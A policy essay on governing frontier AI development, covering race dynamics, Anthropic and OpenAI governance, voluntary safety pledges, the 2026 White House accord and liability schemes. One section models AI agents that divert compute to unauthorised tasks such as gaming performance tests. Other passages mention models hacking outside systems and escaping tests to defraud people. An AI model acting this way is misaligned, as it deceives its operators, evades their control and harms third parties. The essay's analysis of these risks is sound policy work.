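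Developers can slow down without stopping forever, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. In the model, disaster is possible only when capabilities are ahead of safety. When the danger of getting ahead is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace together. At intermediate danger, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and at high danger, constant racing is no longer stable.

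These results assume that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a time before its release. A firm that secretly breaks away from the safe pace can build a lead during that delay, before its rival speeds up in response. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and the discount rate is 3, the outcome depends on how long the delay lasts. Safety in this example advances at half a firm's top speed, and disaster arrives at a rate of 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. By their formula, a firm gets 0.40 from keeping to the safe pace and 0.34 if both race from the start. Breaking away secretly yields 0.38 if the rival finds out after 0.3 time units, so the firm does better by keeping to the safe pace. If the rival finds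 out only after a full unit, breaking away yields 0.41 and the restraint collapses. The break-even delay is about 0.6 units.

The units don't convert to months, but the mechanism applies directly to internal deployment. California's confidential reports on internal risks may inform state officials, but they don't reassure competitors, who never see them.

### Whether prices restrain misaligned AI agents

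Markets might also affect safety through the prices businesses face when they use AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent splits the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test, and the owner can't directly control the split. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

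Falling wages somewhat discourage AI agents from diverting capacity. When agents divert a lot of it, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. If output rises with the square root of useful AI work and the number of workers is fixed, cutting that work to a quarter halves output but doubles the value of one more unit. An agent that cares about profit then has more reason to return to its assigned work.

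However, diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely. Suppose it created a 50% chance of losing 80% of output. Firms would then expect to keep 60% of their income, so the doubled return would be worth 1.2 times the original. The loss would not reduce the agent's score on the unauthorised task. This can produce two stable outcomes in the same economy, one with little diversion and high profits and another with a lot of diversion and low profits.

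Each investor in AI capacity treats the shared risk as given, although investors create it together. In Pinter's one-sector economy, they may therefore invest too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With two sectors, the result can reverse. If more AI capacity in device-making makes software relatively scarce, software prices rise, and the agents in software firms may return to useful work. Total diversion from useful work can then fall, in which case investors were putting too little into device-making. A tax on AI capacity would help in one sector and do harm in the other.

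Pinter's central estimates imply little diversion for now, but they are weak evidence about the real economy because they come from asking frontier AI models for plausible values. The discipline of prices also works only on an agent that cares about profit.

### Competing to be safe

Developers can also compete for a reputation as the safest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and cites it as part of the reason for founding Anthropic. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

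The two-firm example suggests that safety-minded staff and customers wouldn't need a very strong influence to keep firms careful. In the example, a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. If staff and customers cut that to below about 73%, neither firm would gain by abandoning caution while the other remained careful. Ending a race that has already begun is harder, because the fast firm's chance of winning would have to fall below about 64%.

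But recruits, like customers, see little of what happens inside a developer. The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's account, and he has an interest in people believing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence about whether they work in the long run.

Safer methods may also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing developers put more compute into capability research, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains, so publishing safety techniques is still worthwhile.

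Amodei admits that a company in the lead can do more to raise other developers' standards, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Even so, he now proposes legislation that would bind every frontier developer, which suggests that he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough. Supporting such a law needn't be a sacrifice, since Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules to reduce the pressure to cut safety in order to keep up.

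### Fewer developers and more concentrated power

If competition makes developers rush, one remedy is to have fewer competitors. If the two firms in the example merged, the new company would take both firms' losses from a disaster into account. Its expected payoff would be 85 from being careful and 40 from being fast, so it would be careful.

The market already tends toward concentration. Vipra and Korinek explain in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2024) that a growing developer can spread the high cost of training over more customers, because running a model is relatively cheap. One model can also serve many industries. In March, Baasch nevertheless saw no problem with concentration and counted "at least five frontier AI labs".

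A merger would stop two firms from racing each other, but it would not make the merged company account for harm to others. Its customers would have no alternative if it raised prices or became careless, and a flaw in its model could affect every business that relied on it. A company that controlled the only frontier models could also have great influence over the government meant to regulate it. The safety gain looks modest by comparison. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6%. If governments can enforce such a rule, they don't need to accept a monopoly to slow the race.

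Gan also considers the opposite of concentration, an idealized form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest adding a cautious public developer, which could lead private firms to be more careful. This would at least avoid leaving frontier AI to one company, but it would give the government a great deal of power.

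### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

The obvious solution to a prisoner's dilemma is for the players to make a deal, and one developer acting alone achieves much less. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is only about a quarter of the drop the common rule would bring. If the prize is small enough relative to the rest of the rivals' business, a little restraint by one developer makes them speed up instead.

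But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from jointly fixing prices or restricting supply. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility. It is reasonable to be suspicious of such agreements, because they can benefit the companies involved, as cartels do. In the two-firm example, a deal to be careful more than doubles each firm's expected result, from 20 to 42.5. An official would therefore need to know a lot about the risks to tell a safety agreement from a conspiracy against customers.

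The law allows some cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which means weighing their effects instead of condemning them automatically. An agreement on how fast to do research differs from one on prices, and could free up chips to serve customers. Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would therefore be harmless, because the model doesn't include prices or customer demand.

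Lawfare points out that fear of antitrust enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating even where it would be legal, and suggests that Congress create safe harbours for work on safety. Congress could model these on its existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

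Developers have cooperated when it protected their own business. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they had founded with Microsoft, to detect Chinese competitors copying their models' abilities. Every member gains from stopping a copier, and none has to give up sales. An agreement to slow down would require each company to give up something that a rival could secretly take, so it would need monitoring and penalties. It would also need permission from antitrust officials. A law that set the same pace for everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

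## Company charters, safety pledges and voluntary accords

Until governments set a common pace for AI development, developers can try to restrict themselves. A company can write a public purpose into its charter and let outsiders choose its directors, or it can publish a promise to stop if its models become too dangerous. These commitments matter most when they are expensive to keep, but that is also when developers have the most reason to change them.

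### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but the law lets them decide how much weight to give each. Courts will generally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it.

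In the earlier example, the directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully choose the six-month delay that costs $2 billion in profit. They could probably also release the model immediately, provided they had considered the people it might harm. The legal form mainly protects directors against shareholder objections if they choose to give up profit, and does little to push them to make that choice.

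A hospital harmed by an early release could not sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders can, and they normally need to hold at least 2% of the company's shares between them. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, listing therefore lowered the threshold from about $30 billion to $2 million. A single wealthy investor who cares about safety can now sue, though winning would still be hard.

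### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among five classes of shares, which it describes in its S-1 filing.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
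| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The Trust is meant to keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four in office in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

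The trustees cannot halt a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen.

The Trust has not always used its power. Before the listing, it could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of those had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

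Others at Anthropic can also bypass the Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Under the new structure, Mowshowitz writes, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The people it is supposed to restrain therefore ultimately decide whether it keeps its power. Outsiders could not check the exact rules before the filing because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, as loops complained in early October.

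Requiring the employees' agreement may not be much of a safeguard. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) uses the episode in *As Anthropic Goes Public* to ask who could say no to Anthropic. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Employees who own shares also lose money if a board stops a profitable model.

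Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The founders have a special share that prevents new shareholders from outvoting them, however many shares the company sells. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A voters. The special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

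Anthropic has also planned for that moment, when its board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms so that a hostile investor could not replace it all at once, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains. Because the Trust controls most seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. These rules should protect a board that wants to delay a model for safety, but they would equally protect a reckless one. Listing does add one check, since investors can sue a company that misleads them about its safety practices.

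### Who controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, and both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring plan, describes the Foundation's powers in its *November Update*. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can at least one other body. The Foundation can stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

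OpenAI accepted 20 conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) identifies the most important as the requirement that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. As written, this is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. Directors deciding on the six-month delay could not consider the $2 billion in lost profit. But much depends on who decides whether a release date is a safety question or a commercial one.

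Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The attorneys general had required the Foundation to add one director without a seat on the company's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The overlap gives the Foundation's directors detailed knowledge of the company, but those who approved a model on one board are unlikely to set aside that judgment when they review it on the other.

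The Foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow, because it owns 26% of the company. That stake would be worth about $360 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was seeking in September. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that a special Class N share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold everything else. Selling would remove the financial conflict, but investors might reasonably worry about a controlling owner with no money at stake.

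Some evidence suggests that these powers have not been enough. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the other hand, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was probably less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

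### What a well-meaning company should charge

Directors who want only to help the public still have to decide what that requires. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask how an AI company with a social mandate should set its prices. A profit-maximising company charges well above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A company that values both profit and public welfare should charge closer to marginal cost, because the efficiency gains from wider use outweigh the effects on inequality in their estimates from American data. But a company that mainly wants to keep the labour market stable should, in the short run, charge more than a profit-maximising one, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers.

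An invented example shows how far apart these prices can be. Suppose a unit of AI work costs 20 dollars to supply, and each unit sold costs displaced workers 30 dollars. Customers would take 100 units if the work were free, and they buy one fewer for each dollar added to the price.

| What the company counts | Best price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 60 | 40 |
| Profit and customers' gains | 20 | 80 |
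| Profit and workers' losses | 75 | 25 |
| Profit, customers' gains and workers' losses | 50 | 50 |

All but the first of these companies could honestly call themselves socially minded. A charter can rule out some motives, but directors with the right motives will still disagree about what to do. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits it to "the long-term benefit of humanity", but its directors can't tell from that phrase whether to charge 20 dollars or 75. The company that charges 20 dollars makes no profit, so it would need another source of money for research, including safety research.

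### How promises to pause have changed

Developers have also made more specific promises, which should leave less room for that kind of disagreement. OpenAI made an early one in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities could be and set safety measures for each. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models advanced faster than it could put those measures in place. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe by scaling recklessly, and Anthropic said it would consult governments before using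 the exception.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception that allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add only a little to an existing risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

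Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to stop development on its own. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan explained at the time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. Anthropic still held that position in October, when Mowshowitz concluded from its S-1 that it would admit embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

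OpenAI's framework developed in a similar direction. In December 2023, the company committed to releasing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continuing development only if that risk was "high" or lower. A revision in April 2025 let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor.

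The companies' reasoning has some merit. In the two-firm race described earlier, a firm that is careful alone gives up most of its expected payoff and lowers the chance of disaster only slightly. A firm gives up less by promising to be careful as long as its rival is, and such a promise can work if each firm can see what the other is doing.

However, the company that wants out of its promise also judges whether the condition has been met. If every developer makes an exception for reckless competitors, each can cite the others and nobody has to stop. Anthropic's February condition has a different weakness. A company is least likely to conclude that it is leading when the race is close, which is when a pause would be hardest to accept. California's law does little about either problem, because developers can rewrite their frameworks.

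### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name the administration now prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

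The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
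4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Its language about hacking follows incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed during the summer. Anthropic already has a board committee on safety and risk, and OpenAI has one on safety and security, so the fourth layer may change little at either company.

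The auditors check whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). As with the Illinois audit, a company could do well even if its controls were designed to do very little. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training or hold back a model, so in this respect the accord is weaker than what Anthropic promised in 2023.

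The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports.

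President Biden's administration also presented voluntary promises as a first step. It obtained commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September while it worked on regulation, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). More than three years later, Congress has not passed a binding law on frontier AI.

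### Whether developers can police themselves

Companies can adopt voluntary measures faster than legislators can pass laws. The six signatories accepted the principle of an external audit within months of the hacking incidents, while Illinois will not require one until 2028. Developers also know more than anyone else about how their models fail, so they are well placed to try new tests and safeguards. If a measure proves useless, they can drop it without waiting for a legislature.

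The best argument for voluntary measures may be that they give legislators something to copy. California passed SB 53 two years after Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety frameworks, so legislators could see what one looked like and knew that companies could operate under one. The disadvantage is that legislators also copied the companies' freedom to set their own standards.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own supervision, even if its leaders mean well. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He thinks Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could do much more to hold companies liable for harm their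 products cause.

Amodei compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay evaluators at an AI company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for a job there, while one earning a similar salary would depend on money from people heavily invested in Anthropic.

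A proposal isn't bad just because it benefits Anthropic, especially if it binds Anthropic too. Karpf's point about money is harder to answer. He compares voluntary evaluation to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. But Enron's audits were mandatory, because American law had required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Enron still chose and paid its auditor, and in 2000 Andersen earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit.

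Congress responded to the Enron scandal in 2002 by restricting what other services auditors could sell their clients and creating a board to inspect auditors. The White House accord includes neither protection. Illinois will make audits of AI developers compulsory, but under the version of its bill before final passage, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did.

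## Making developers pay for harm

A government can let a developer decide whether to release a model but charge it for all the harm the model causes other people. The developer would then have reason to avoid that harm even if its directors cared only about profit. Economists call such a charge a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who proposed the idea in 1920.

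*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares two forms of this tax. The government can charge a developer before release for the harm it expects the model to do, or wait and charge for the harm that actually happens. Full legal liability affects the developer in the same way as the later charge, but the money goes to the victims instead of the government.

In the earlier example, immediate release carried a 2% chance of $1,000 billion of harm, and six months of testing cut that chance to 0.5%. An upfront tax equal to the expected harm would be $20 billion for releasing now and $5 billion for waiting. A fully liable developer would pay nothing unless the disaster happened, but would pay the same amounts on average. The table, in billions of dollars, shows how the developer's choice changes if it has few assets or thinks the risks are much smaller than the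 regulator does.

| The developer's situation | Release now | Wait six months | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 10 − 20 = −10 | 8 − 5 = 3 | Wait |
| Full liability, but only 5 to lose | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 8 − 0.025 = 7.975 | Release |
| Full liability, but it thinks both risks are one twentieth as large | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 | Release |
| Upfront tax, with the same optimistic beliefs | 10 − 20 = −10 | 8 − 5 = 3 | Wait |

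Full liability fails here whenever the developer's risk estimates are below about 13% of the regulator's. The upfront tax still works because the regulator sets it using its own estimates and collects it before any harm occurs. But if the developer is right, the tax delays a useful model. The choice between the two forms of tax therefore depends partly on whose risk estimates to trust.

### Why taxes fail when beliefs are private

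In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can release a system, wait, or first test it on a limited number of users. After learning something about the harm from the test, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. A good tax has to lead the developer to choose both the right test size and the right final decision.

If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax on actual harm achieves this. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less tax and exposes too many people to the risks. A developer that is certain its system is harmless ignores the tax.

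A tax on expected harm can correct for a developer's optimism only if the regulator knows how optimistic the developer is. The developer in the model suffers from the harm like everyone else, so a worried developer already holds back a little and needs a lower tax. Its beliefs also affect what it expects to learn from a test, and so how many people it wants to include. Because the ideal tax adjusts for both effects, a developer can pay less tax by pretending to be more worried than it is, so the regulator can't rely on what the developer says it believes.

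A regulator that charges every developer the same rate per user can still get the final release decision right, by charging nothing for a beneficial system and taking all the revenue from a harmful one. But a single rate can't make every test the right size. In the model, a test's size depends on the ratio of the expected benefit of learning about the system to the downside of exposing one more person to it. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that puts this ratio twice as high runs a test four times as large, for example on 16% of the population instead of 4%. Even at the best single rate, optimistic developers test on too many people and worried ones on too few.

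A regulator can avoid this problem by setting the size of the test directly, so Guerreiro and colleagues prefer required testing followed by a decision on release. They note that a tax could achieve the same result by confiscating the revenue of any developer that ran a test of the wrong size, but such a tax would in effect be a testing requirement.

Taxes fall short of the best possible outcome in the model, but a tax that stopped harmful final releases would still be a large improvement on the present. The model also measures outcomes by society's beliefs, so it can't show that a regulator should overrule a developer that understands the system better.

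### Negligence and strict liability

US tort law, which covers wrongful injuries, already lets victims sue AI developers for at least some harms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls this the country's default way of governing frontier AI.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. If courts decided that reasonable care meant six months of testing, the developer in the example would expect to lose 10 billion dollars if it released now and to keep its full profit of 8 billion if it waited. It would wait, but if the disaster happened anyway, the victims would get nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was, so it expects only 3 billion from waiting.

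Negligence law works only if judges and juries can tell how much testing was enough, and victims have to prove that the developer did less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, calls this an impossible burden because a few companies hold the evidence. It wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, as for other extremely hazardous activities. "Impossible" is a bit strong, since people who sue can usually demand internal documents. But a jury would still have to decide whether a safety test was good enough when experts disagree about it.

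Strict liability can also stop useful releases. Suppose the developer would earn only 4 billion dollars after six months of testing, while everyone else still gained 17 billion. It would expect to pay 5 billion in damages, so it would abandon the model, although society could expect a net gain of 16 billion from it. A developer liable only for negligence would release it.

Ball mainly objects that courts are expensive and erratic. American courts adopted strict liability for many products after an influential restatement of the law in 1964, and by the 1980s makers of vaccines and aircraft were struggling to afford or even find insurance. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so they set no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries.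 High legal costs don't by themselves weaken deterrence, because the developer pays the whole sum whoever receives it. Erratic awards are a bigger problem, because a developer that can't predict how much a safety measure will save it has less reason to pay for one.

### When the developer cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. The example's limit of 5 billion dollars fits a young company better than it fits Anthropic. Waiting becomes worthwhile at about 133 billion dollars, and Anthropic has more than that from its cash and share sale. But a disaster that cost 1 trillion dollars would still bankrupt Anthropic and leave most victims unpaid.

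One remedy is compulsory insurance. If insurers knew the odds of harm and charged only for the risk, 100 billion dollars of cover would cost 2 billion for an immediate release and 0.5 billion after six months of testing. The developer would save 1.5 billion by waiting but lose 2 billion in profit, so it would still release immediately. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the developer had to buy more than 133 billion of cover. An insurer facing a loss that large would have good reason to inspect the developer's tests, but Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

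*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors. The bonds are modelled on catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand more interest from a riskier developer, so dangerous behaviour would raise that developer's cost of capital. Bonds might draw on more money than insurers have, but investors would have to judge the risk from outside the company. The proposal concentrates on unpredictable behaviour by present-day systems, where bonds would probably work best because investors could learn from past accidents.

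In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) goes further and proposes making the government the insurer. Trout argues that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, so they already carry this risk without being paid for it. Under the proposal, developers above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover damage that private insurers can't.

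The United States has a similar scheme for nuclear power, but the government calculated the fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely. Trout wants fees to be based on risk, which he would estimate by surveying experts, including those at the developers.

To encourage honest answers, Trout uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say, and they earn a bonus if their answer is more common than respondents predicted on average. For example, if 30% of experts think a disaster has more than a 1% chance, but the average prediction was that only 15% would think so, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so an honest answer has a good chance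 of earning the bonus if most other respondents are honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees low. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, they want to overstate it, because the ideal tax is lower for a developer that is worried about the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, fining collusion, and making sure most respondents are independent. It may be hard to find enough experts who understand frontier models and have no ties to the industry.

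Another weakness is that Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, a company that tested for six months would pay the same as one that didn't, much like the nuclear operators.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers support. The formula Trout borrows takes the square root of each contribution to a project, adds the roots together, and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If a project has a single contribution of $4 million, the government adds nothing. If it has four contributions of $1 million, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

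### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could instead make developers pay more for small accidents that suggest a large one was possible. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a harm is correlated with a risk too large for anyone to insure. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might qualify. Ordinary damages would cover Hugging Face's losses, but the incident also revealed that OpenAI could lose control of its models in a way that might do far more harm next time.

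Suppose near misses are ten times as common as disasters, so that the chance of a near miss is 20% if the developer releases immediately and 5% if it tests for six months first. The developer would then wait if it expected to pay more than about $13 billion for each near miss, a tenth of what it would have to expect to lose in a disaster before it chose to wait. A company with $5 billion still couldn't pay that much, but Anthropic could.

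Trout objects that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe, and their guesses would vary widely. A developer might decide that spending on good lawyers was safer than spending on safety research. These objections are serious, but near misses, unlike surveys, are evidence of what a developer's models have done. Legislators could reduce the guesswork by listing the kinds of accident that qualify and the damages for each.

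### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball proposes that private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, set safety standards for frontier developers. A developer that chose to join and met the standard would get a certificate protecting it from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract business. Ball thinks certifiers could adapt to new technology faster than a government agency, and could let developers share sensitive safety information without breaking antitrust law.

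Ball thinks a certified developer should probably still be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. But if a criminal used the model to commit fraud, the developer would be protected from the victims' lawsuits.

The main objection is that this protection weakens deterrence. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from misuse and the certifier requires only three months of testing. A certified developer would have no financial reason to test for the other three months, or to fix a danger the certifier missed. Developers would also choose among competing certifiers, which would tempt certifiers to be lenient, just as auditors are tempted when their clients choose and pay them.

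If the certifier required six months, a fully liable developer would have good reason to join because the certificate would raise its expected result from 3 billion dollars to 8 billion. But the certificate would be worth only 25 million to a developer with just 5 billion to lose, which could expect 9.9 billion by releasing now without one. Ball's offer therefore appeals most to the companies that lawsuits already restrain. To bring in the others, legislators would have to either increase liability for developers that refuse to join or make certification compulsory.

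Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from liability if they publish information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat, 2025). The bill requires less than Ball's proposal, since a developer could presumably earn the shield by honestly describing weak precautions.

### Where liability stands in December 2026

Congress has passed none of the several liability proposals before it. The most ambitious is in the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would also give the government powers over the models themselves.

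The Hugging Face break-in looks like the clearest kind of case for this rule. A deliberate attack by a customer would fit less easily, since the model would be doing what its user intended. The rule could therefore coexist with protection like Ball's, which covers misuse. The sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

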